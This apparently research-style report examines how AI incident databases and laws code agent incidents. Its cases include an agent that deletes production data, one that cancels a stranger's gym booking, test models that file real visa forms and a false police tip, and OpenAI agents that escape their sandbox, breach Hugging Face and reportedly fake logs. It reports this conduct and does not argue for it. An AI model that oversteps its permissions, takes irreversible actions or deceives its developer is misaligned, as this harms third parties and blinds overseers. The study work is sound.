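Nine seconds is also a poor measure of the time available to intervene. Crane uses the figure for the deletion request, which probably nobody could have stopped once the agent sent it. Someone watching the agent search for a token might have had longer, but neither account says how long that search took. The field should therefore record the time from the first visible sign of trouble until the action took effect. Railway's new 48-hour delay belongs under reversibility, because it lets a customer undo a deletion after requesting it.

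AIID lists PocketOS, its customers and "car rental businesses" as harmed parties. The last two overlap, and the list omits the people waiting for their cars. AIID does not name Railway as a party, but it includes Railway's API, which is ordinary software, among the implicated AI systems. A field for the service the agent acted on would let AIID record Railway correctly. This matters because Railway's design determined what the token could do and how easily anyone could recover the data.

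### A stranger on a gym waitlist

An agent may harm someone who has no connection with it. An Australian man named Andrew asked an agent to book gym classes for him. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software for running personal agents. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the agent found it could book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's normal limit.

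Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system did not check whether a user was cancelling their own reservation or someone else's. The agent tested this flaw by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked it to undo the removal, it replied "I can't add them back", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

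| Field | PocketOS | Gym waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Deleted a storage volume | Cancelled a stranger's place |
| Intended permission | Work in staging; token for managing domains | Book classes for Andrew |
| Permission available | Whole Railway account | Cancel any member's reservation, because of a flaw |
| Permission used | Delete production data | Cancel one reservation |
| Approval checkpoint | Did not cover API deletions | None reported |
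| Steps since last human input | At least two | Not reported |
| Time to intervene | Not reported; the deletion took about nine seconds | Not reported |
| Technical reversibility | No undo through the API | None, according to the agent |
| Practical recovery | Full, after more than 30 hours | Not reported |
| Remaining harm | A day's disruption and emergency work | Possibly a missed class |
| Who bore the loss | PocketOS, rental firms and their customers | The removed member |

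The agent's failure to restore the place does not prove that the removal was irreversible. Replit's agent had wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, and the gym's staff might have been able to put the member back by hand. But they would have had to do so before the class, because restoring the place afterwards would have been useless. A recovery field should allow for such a deadline.

The case also shows a weakness in counting steps since the last human input. The count might be very low here because Andrew had just asked about the waitlist, but he had asked only whether something was possible and had not approved removing anyone. A low count means only that a person was recently involved, so coders need to record separately whether the last input authorised the action.

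The removed member had not chosen to use the agent and had no way to stop it. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) says such misuse "can indirectly harm other users", which understates the harm to this person, because the agent cancelled their place directly. The AI Incident Database lists the removed member as a harmed party, but alongside four broad groups that include all "OpenClaw users". It should record known and possible victims in separate fields.

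The harm was probably small, because the member was on a waitlist and might not have got into the class anyway. The outcome may never become public. AI Incident Database editors date the incident to 30 April 2026, and the press reported it in August.

### How rarely public sources fill the fields

Wang and colleagues list five things that they say neither AIID nor the AIAAIC Repository records: the agent's autonomy level, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who bore it. This slightly understates what AIID covers, since it has a field for harmed parties and an optional autonomy code in the CSET taxonomy. It has nothing comparable for the other three.

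Adding fields to incident records does not supply the missing facts. AIR has gaps on tool access in all 487 records and on safeguards in 390. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information to analyse agents' authority, the reversibility of their actions or the size of financial losses.

The field may be completely empty partly because it requires a full list of the agent's tools and privileges. Public sources sometimes contain at least part of this information, as Crane and Abdelwahab both describe what the PocketOS token could do. A simpler question, such as whether the agent had more access than its task required, would probably get more answers.

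Missing values limit what anyone can calculate. If coders know the answer for a share k of records, and a share p of those have some property, the share in the whole database lies between

kp and kp + (1 − k)

AIR has information on safeguards in 97 of 487 records, so k is about 0.2. If safeguards failed in half of those 97, the share of all 487 records in which they failed could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The range is 80 percentage points wide whatever the value of p. These 97 records are not a random sample either, because companies seldom report safeguards that worked.

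### A report format for compromised agents

Much of the missing information exists in companies' logs. In their 2026 proposal for reporting security incidents, Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list 17 kinds of information that a report on a compromised agent might need. They fall into three groups:

- **The agent's path to the incident:** messages, written reasoning, data sources, data read and changed, and possible and actual autonomy.
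- **Its capabilities:** trust boundaries, available and used tools, effects on the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation, and authentication tokens.
- **Its parts:** the planned and actual arrangement of any sub-agents, how software coordinated them, and their messages to one another.

The most useful idea is to pair what an agent could do with what it did. The OECD's autonomy code covers only what the agent could do, and AIR's covers only what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues compare the gap to that in phone apps, which often request more permissions than they use. In the PocketOS case, the agent had access to the whole Railway account and used it for one request.

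The delegation fields would show whether an agent acted under a user's identity or its own, and who started the chain of instructions. The memory fields would show when the agent read or changed its memory. Investigators need to know this because an attacker can plant instructions there long before they cause any harm.

The proposal covers attacks on agents, and nobody attacked PocketOS's. Pustozerova and colleagues note that their description of the agent could also serve for incidents without an attacker. But it needs additions, because the list describes the agent in detail and says little about the consequences. The table compares it with the fields derived from PocketOS:

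| Field | Closest item in the proposal | Where the answer usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Actual tool use | News |
| Permission granted and used | Available and actual tools; tokens; identity | Company statements or logs |
| Approval checkpoint | Possible and actual autonomy, in part | Product documentation and logs |
| Steps since last human input | Messages and tool use, if someone counts them | Logs |
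| Time to intervene | Could follow from time-stamped messages and actions | Logs |
| Reversibility and recovery | None | Service provider or victim |
| Who bore the loss | None | News |

An investigator would need evidence from the agent's developer, the service it acted on and the people affected. Even a complete log from Cursor would not show whether Railway had offsite backups, because the agent had no part in the recovery. It also would not show what happened at the rental counters.

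Such logs can contain passwords, personal messages and trade secrets, and a compromised agent might alter them to hide an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to store them in a form that resists tampering and to publish much less than they keep. For example, a public record could give a token's scope without the token itself. Crane left the token out when publishing the agent's command.

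The experts did not settle which items should be mandatory. They suggested replacing free text with broad categories, so that a rare combination of details does not identify the organisation. That would suit confidential reports, but in the PocketOS case it would have hidden the most useful detail, which is how a token for managing domains came to be used to delete a database.

### Whether a mostly empty field is worth having

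The case against such fields is that they take time to fill in and invite bad statistics. An incident is easy to code when a founder discloses as much as Crane did, but the fields stay blank when a company publishes nothing. A count of irreversible deletions would therefore partly reflect how much the victims had published. Users may also read a blank as "no", although under AIR's rules a source's silence is not evidence that a safeguard was missing.

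But people can also use a database to find individual cases rather than compile statistics, and one well-documented record is enough for that, even when a field is 80% empty. An engineer at another hosting company could search for deletions without an undo, find PocketOS, and check whether their own API has the same gap.

Some fields also take more work to fill in than others. Editors can usually find the action type and who bore the loss in news reports, so databases could require both now. Permissions, checkpoints and the three aspects of reversibility should be optional, with separate values for "none", "not reported" and "not yet researched". Counting steps or measuring the time to intervene would mostly waste an editor's time, so these fields belong in reports from companies that have the logs.

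## Severity when no harm followed: the visa applications

The PocketOS deletion left rental firms without their bookings, so a coder can rate its severity from the harm it caused. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models also went beyond their tasks but apparently hurt nobody. A coder has to rate those by judging what harm they might have caused.

### Twenty applications and a false tip

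Anthropic gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A State Department official said that one was filed in May and 19 in August, that the department had processed none of them, and that the model had not hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

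In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the agencies' names and described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running a test on randomly selected websites and presented itself as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip, dated 18 July, was marked as spam and nobody investigated it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times. It could have done more harm than the visa applications, because detectives have to take such information seriously. The clearest demand on police time came afterwards, when officials met Anthropic's representatives,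 as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) mentions.

### Incident, near harm, hazard or nothing

Coded by hand under the three main definitions, the cases look like this:

| Definition | Visa applications | False tip | Both, if lost staff time is harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Issue, or near harm if a check at the department stopped them | Near harm, if the spam marking stopped it | Incident, if the loss exceeds ordinary friction |
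| OECD | Hazard or nothing | Hazard | Incident, on a broad reading of harm to communities |
| CSET | Harm issue | Harm issue, arguably a near-miss | Harm event |

Under AIID's rules, the visa case is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The case meets that condition if the department's screening rejected the applications, but not if they failed because the model left them incomplete. Whether AIID would admit the case as an incident may therefore depend on why the department processed none of the applications, which Curi and colleagues do not report.

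Under the OECD's definition, the case is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. It could if the model entered a real person's details, because a false application could count against that person later. If harm was not plausible, a strict coder would record nothing. Under CSET's scheme, the case resembles the self-driving car at the empty junction, so it is a harm issue but not a near-miss.

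The last column of the table depends on what counts as harm. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. It also told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", although nobody had publicly identified one. A coder who counts the unauthorized use itself as harm would call the visa case an incident, but unauthorized use does not clearly fit the OECD's list of harms.

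The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by its operator (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). As Hoefer points out, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the visa case appears to fit. EchoLeak would not, because an agent that obeys an attacker's prompt injection is not acting uninstructed. The definition still requires a judgement about severity, because someone has to decide which actions are "significant".

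The agencies' near-miss also differs from AIID's near harm. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If the visa model had opened the live form and then stopped, that might have been a control near-miss. But it submitted the form, so the event was probably a control incident, even though AIID might class it only as an issue.

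### Three judgements instead of one score

The MIT tracker would probably rate the visa case "negligible" in all 13 of its harm categories. Ranking events without reported harm requires rating their potential severity, which means judging the worst credible outcome, how likely it was, and which barrier stopped it.

The barrier to harm may be luck, a safeguard, the system's limited capability or a person who noticed the problem. A safeguard will probably work again if nobody removes it. Luck may not recur, and limited capability stops being a barrier when the developer builds a more capable model.

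Two coders could reasonably disagree about the visa case as follows. The scores are invented and run from 1 (lowest) to 5.

| Judgement | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | Consular staff waste a few hours (2) | A real person's later application fails because of a false record (4) |
| Likelihood | Low (2) | Very low (1) |
| Barrier | Safeguard: the department screens out incomplete forms | Limited capability: the model did not finish the forms |
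| Outcome × likelihood | 4 | 4 |

Both codings are compatible with the public facts. The OECD describes risk as a function of probability and severity, and multiplying the two is a common way to combine them. The product here is 4 for both coders, so a database that stored only the product would show perfect agreement even though they disagree about all three judgements.

The disagreement also has practical consequences, because the first coder would be content to leave the problem to the State Department, while the second would want Anthropic to keep its test models away from live forms before it tries a stronger model. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. This response was closer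 to the second coder's view.

"Limited capability" is hard to code because the same weakness can cause an event and limit its damage. Anthropic described the visa model as an unreleased research model that was not at the frontier, and said the model might have closed the practice copy by mistake. A stronger model might have completed the applications, or might have kept the practice copy open and never visited the live site.

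Anthropic discovered the visa incidents only in late September, so human notice was not what prevented harm. With the false tip, human notice prevented harm only if an officer, rather than a spam filter, marked it.

The number of attempts complicates the likelihood rating. If each of the 20 applications had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

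But if the same missing answer stopped all 20, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay near 1%.

### What else would have had to change

Counterfactual harm here means harm that would have occurred if something had gone differently. The Kiro outage really happened, so a coder could ask which single change would have prevented it. In the visa case, the coder has to keep adding hypothetical changes until harm results, and enough changes can turn almost any event into a disaster.

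The second coder's outcome would have required at least three things: the model completing a form, the form containing a real person's details, and an official adding it to that person's record. The false tip needed only one change to waste a detective's time, because someone would probably have read it if it had not gone to spam. That is a good reason to code the tip as the closer call.

A database could ask coders to list every change they assumed, but the number of changes is only a rough guide to how close the harm was. Three independent changes that each had a 50% chance would all happen 12.5% of the time, while a single change might have had only a 5% chance. The count also depends on whether coders treat a step as one change or two.

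Developers can test some of these assumptions by rerunning a model under different conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions falsely described the tests as a simulation without internet access. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

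A similar experiment could show how often the visa model would have completed the form, but not what a consular officer would have done with a completed one.

### Hindsight, speculation and agreement

A coder who knows that the State Department processed nothing may see that result as inevitable. Publicity can have the opposite effect, because a coder who reads that a White House task force considers an event fraudulent may imagine a worse outcome than the facts support. The task force was announcing that companies must report such events, so it had a reason to stress how serious they are, just as Anthropic had a reason to stress their small impact.

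The two descriptions are compatible, because "fraudulent" describes what the model did and "minimal" describes the result. Anthropic's severity ratings mix conduct and result. For the four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic considered that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, acted alone and never tried to hide evidence. It later judged the visa and police cases to be significantly less severe. The criteria it used for the cybersecurity cases are sensible for judging a model's conduct, but a coder should not copy the rating into a field for potential harm, because a model that acts openly and alone can still do a great deal of damage.

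A database could reduce hindsight bias by giving coders an account that stops at submission. They would rate the worst outcome and its likelihood, then read the ending and name the barrier that prevented harm. The database could also limit speculation by requiring coders to write out the path to harm and give a known mechanism or a precedent for each step.

There seems to be no published measure of how well coders of AI incidents agree on potential severity. The available figures, such as Mylius's estimate for the MIT tracker, are for harm that happened. Agreement on harm that did not happen will probably be lower, because two coders have to imagine the same outcome before they can agree on how bad it would have been. A reliability test should report agreement on each of the three judgements separately, because coders who disagree on the judgements may still arrive at the same product by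 coincidence.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for further cybersecurity incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

At this scale, even a very accurate reviewer produces many false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 920 false alarms to find four real incidents.

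Anthropic found the visa applications because it lowered its severity threshold. According to Rijo, it first searched runs with internet access for cases as severe as the earlier four, and then for milder ones. The company therefore had to judge severity before any outside coder had a case to rate. Rijo also notes that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether such behaviour is common.

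Incident databases were not built for this volume. Curi and colleagues link to an Axios story from September about thousands of AI security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. AIID had been collecting incidents worldwide for more than five years when it gave the PocketOS deletion the number 1469. If its editors admitted every event that the two companies logged, those events could outnumber everything else in the database.

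Coders could count the 20 visa applications as one incident, two (May and August) or 20. The best choice is one record with a field for the number of attempts, because the same kind of failure seems to have produced all the applications.

### Realized harm only, or precursors too

A database that records only realized harm avoids most of these difficulties. Editors can often check whether someone lost money or missed a flight, but not whether someone would have. The rule also avoids penalising companies that look for incidents. If the database included incidents that caused no harm, Anthropic, which searched its transcripts and reported what it found, would look worse than a company that never searched.

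Precursors also have no natural limit. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in the automated monitor, describes a laboratory study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. According to its summary, no real-world harm occurred. A total that weighted this study the same as 20 filings on a live government website would mean little.

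The visa case itself is the best argument for recording precursors. The model filed one application in May, and nobody seems to have noticed. If someone had caught it and worked out the cause, Anthropic might have blocked the live form before the model filed the other 19 in August.

Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. A large enough collection could also show which alarming events rarely lead to harm, which would help companies decide what to ignore. For rare but very large harms, precursors may be the only evidence available in time. Hoefer also sees a risk in such records, because a candid account of a failure is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to engineers. Companies may write less candidly if they expect their reports to lead to lawsuits.

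The MIT tracker's national-security view is one attempt to code more than realized harm, with threat fields for novelty, imminence and autonomy. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, the visa case would rate fairly high on autonomy, since nobody told the model to use the live site, and low on imminence. Novelty is harder to judge because agents had already strayed outside test environments. Such fields can help an analyst choose which cases to read, but they do not identify the barrier that prevented harm.

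On balance, databases should record precursors but leave them out of their harm totals, much as AIR separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. To keep the number of precursors manageable, they could record one only if the system acted on someone outside the developer's test environment and a source describes the event in enough detail to trace a path to harm. The police tip would qualify, but the laboratory study would not. The visa applications would qualify if the model had used real people's details. Companies could publish the remaining logged events as totals, along with the number of transcripts they searched and the threshold they used.

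## Legal definitions and database fields: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Unlike Anthropic's visa applications, the breach had an identifiable victim. California officials nevertheless said that the state's AI law did not require a report. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Each law defines a reportable incident differently, and none of the definitions matches the fields that incident databases use.

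### What the two companies reported

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that, to measure its models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents that had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. They found ways to do both and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

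Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data. It had rebuilt the compromised machines and informed law enforcement, but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

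Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It also cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are relevant to one clause of California's law.

### The legal tests

Four sets of rules are relevant:

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | In force |
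|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not yet for most high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Since 1 January 2026 |
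| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but sets a higher bar. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an AI system's malfunction or an incident involving it must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
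- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that a July amendment postponed the related duties of deployers to December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses.

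The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Commitment 9 of the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, explains how. The code largely repeats the Act's deadlines but adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks.

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

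- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

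A catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition but keeps a shorter deadline than California's.

### The breach, clause by clause

| Clause | Facts | Met? |
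|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | | |
| Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and rebuilt its machines | Probably not |
| Fundamental rights | Depends on whether the agents exposed personal data | Unclear |
| Property or environment | Stolen credentials and repair work | Arguable |
| **EU code of practice** | | |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI's models broke into another company | Very probably |
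| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | | |
| Weights | No injury | No |
| Catastrophe | Nothing near the threshold | No |
| Loss of control | Control lost, but no injury | No |
| Deception | Agents reportedly faked logs | Arguable |

The EU's fundamental-rights clause may apply because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and a regulator could find an infringement if the agents took personal data. The property clause applies only if the damage was "serious", and neither company has said how much the damage cost.

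The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better, and may be why OpenAI notified the authorities. Notifying them was not an admission that the event met the definition, because a cautious company may report when it is unsure. The EU duties also may not cover an internal model that its developer never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach makes that harder for OpenAI to argue.

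Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. These statements are easy to accept for three of the four categories. No one died or was injured, so the extent to which OpenAI lost control doesn't affect whether those categories apply.

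The deception category is harder to dismiss. The law's exclusion, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym tested hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Under the quoted wording, if agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion arguably does not apply, and the outcome would depend on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither of the two official statements that Mission Local quotes addresses this.

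An event below the reporting threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

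*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53's loss-of-control category, each of these incidents would be reportable only if it caused death or injury. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen the law.

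An incident database would apply a much lower threshold. Under AIID's definition, the breach is an incident because an AI system harmed an identifiable company. It also fits the OECD's definition, which includes harm to property even when the harm isn't serious.

### When the clock starts

A deadline also needs a starting date. SB 53's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, according to KQED, while the Assembly's analysis counts them from the incident itself. OpenAI's timeline offers several candidates:

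| Possible start | Date in 2026 | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | Late May | Mid-June |
| OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | 5 July | 20 July |
| Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 26 July |
| A security alert led OpenAI to investigate | 19 July | 3 August |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 20 July | 4 August |

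The first two dates precede the breach, so a deadline could run from them only for the earlier escapes from isolation. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communications. The date alone does not determine whether a company "discovers" something when one team sees it or only when someone understands it.

AIID's single incident date would hide all of this. Hoefer makes a similar point about the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned about it in October. A database could record four dates: the first warning sign, the harmful event, the developer's recognition of its system's role, and the first notice to an authority or victim.

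### From legal elements to database fields

| Legal element | Closest existing field | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | CSET's counts of people killed and injured | Exact |
| Serious harm to health, property or environment | MIT tracker's severity for each harm category | Partial: the law's "serious" has no fixed level on the scale |
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | MIT tracker's infrastructure category | Partial: no field for reversibility |
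| Breach of fundamental-rights duties | CSET's harm to rights and liberties | Partial: harm to a right may not breach a legal duty |
| "Directly or indirectly" leads to harm | CSET's direct link | Partial: excludes indirect links |
| Unauthorised access to weights | MIT category for attacks on AI systems | Partial: does not single out weights |
| Loss of control | Autonomy level in CSET or AIR | Partial: measures independence |
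| Deception of the developer | None | No field |
| Evaluation designed to elicit deception | AIR's "research demonstration" | Partial: does not record what a test was for |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | None | No field |
| Date the developer became aware | None | No field |

Death and injury is the only element of the legal definitions that exactly matches a database field, and it is also the easiest for outsiders to verify. A database could therefore identify most cases that meet the EU's rule on deaths, but few that meet SB 53's rule on deception.

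An agent's autonomy is a poor measure of whether its developer has lost control of it. A developer can let an agent work alone for hours and still be able to stop it, while an agent that needs permission for most actions might escape through one that doesn't require it. In the Hugging Face breach, the relevant facts are that the agents crossed the boundaries of their test and that OpenAI did not notice in time. A "boundary crossed" field, with values such as test environment, internal network and outside organisation, would record the crossings without requiring coders to judge whether control was lost.

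Three more factual fields would close much of the gap:

- Did anyone, or any model, gain access to a model's weights without permission?
- Did the system mislead its developer, and what is the evidence?
- If the event happened during a test, what was the test designed to measure?

Evidence for the deception field should come from a source other than the agents' own account. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

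The table depends on the exact wording of each law. For example, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes SB 53's weights category with "property damage" among the outcomes, but Sidhu and colleagues' version does not include it. A published mapping should therefore give the section number and date of the text it uses.

### Why a database cannot decide what is "material"

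Suppose the deception field says "yes" for the Hugging Face breach, with METR's report as the source. An editor still could not mark SB 53's deception category as met, because "materially increased" requires a comparison:

increase = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the probability of a catastrophe given what the event revealed, and p₀ is a baseline. The law's quoted definition doesn't specify the baseline or how large the increase must be. If an analyst raised the estimate from one in a million to three in a million, the estimated risk would triple, but the absolute increase would be only two in a million. Both descriptions are accurate, so lawyers on each side would use the one that supported their case.

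The choice of baseline matters just as much. The research model behind the breach probably posed a greater risk than an earlier model. When OpenAI later reran the test with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that customers using OpenAI's public products faced a smaller risk, but those protections do not reduce the risk from tests that run without them.

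The event may also have revealed a risk without increasing it. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which implies that the danger already existed. The word "demonstrates" in the statute may cover a risk that an event only reveals, but a court or regulator would have to confirm this.

Editors also lack the evidence. A volunteer who works from news reports has less access than the investigators did, and the investigators were limited too. METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's records, but according to Mission Local, their investigation covered only 18 days and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The attorney general used subpoenas but, according to the complaint, received mostly public information and redacted messages.

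A database can record decisions that others have made. For example, it can record "below the SB 53 threshold, according to Cal OES", which is a fact with a source and a date. Entering "not a critical safety incident" would mean recording the editor's own legal opinion.

### Testing escalation rules on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined more generally whether reporting criteria identify the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents chosen to cover different types of risk. Their work reflects the law as of April 2026, three months before the breach.

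The criteria form a flowchart. The first steps determine whether AI was a cause, whether an exclusion applies (such as for military uses), and whether the incident requires immediate escalation. Help with a chemical or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control all require it, even without confirmed harm. Other incidents are then checked for related events, severity, spread across borders, irreversibility and near misses.

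| Result | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 5 | Claude Code espionage; mass deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; two Russian influence campaigns |
| Alert | 2 | Exposed database of an agent platform; agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | 3 | Alleged ricin plot; military targeting; failure to alert police before a school shooting |

The flowchart worked best for sudden events with a clear role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to assess. Users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour with Grok at the peak, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, below the 4 that the flowchart requires. Gomez and colleagues escalated both incidents by grouping related cases and rating them together.

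That success is less secure than it looks in the table. Elsewhere they write that neither incident reached level 4 in any category when they used the scale's numerical definitions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores. If a coder applied the definitions strictly, the two incidents would probably not escalate.

From these tests and a reading of the laws, they identify four reasons why reporting rules miss incidents:

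- Most triggers require confirmed harm, although the developer may see only the dangerous act.
- The rules assess each incident alone and miss harm that accumulates.
- Some thresholds are impractical. A developer cannot easily test for a breach of fundamental-rights law, while SB 53's limit of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes serious but smaller events.
- The rules assume events with a beginning and an end, which excludes constant, low-level harm across many users.

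For harms that occur constantly, they propose that companies measure the normal rate and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. This would suit the signs of distress among ChatGPT users, but companies would have to agree on categories and publish figures continuously.

The evidence supports the list of problems better than any estimate of how common they are, because ten selected incidents cannot establish a rate of missed cases. The test also applied the flowchart rather than the EU or Californian rules. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and report no measure of agreement between coders.

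The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify for immediate escalation because OpenAI lost control of its agents, although "loss of control" also needs defining here. In the sample, the example of that risk was the agent that attacked the software maintainer, and it led only to an alert.

### GovAI's proposals

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, would widen what companies must report. One would add near misses, and could have covered the agents' earlier escapes, before they reached another company. The other would add incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and matters more for the breach itself.

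Kara also wants developers to preserve specified data as evidence and wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell which model had carried them out, and days passed before OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

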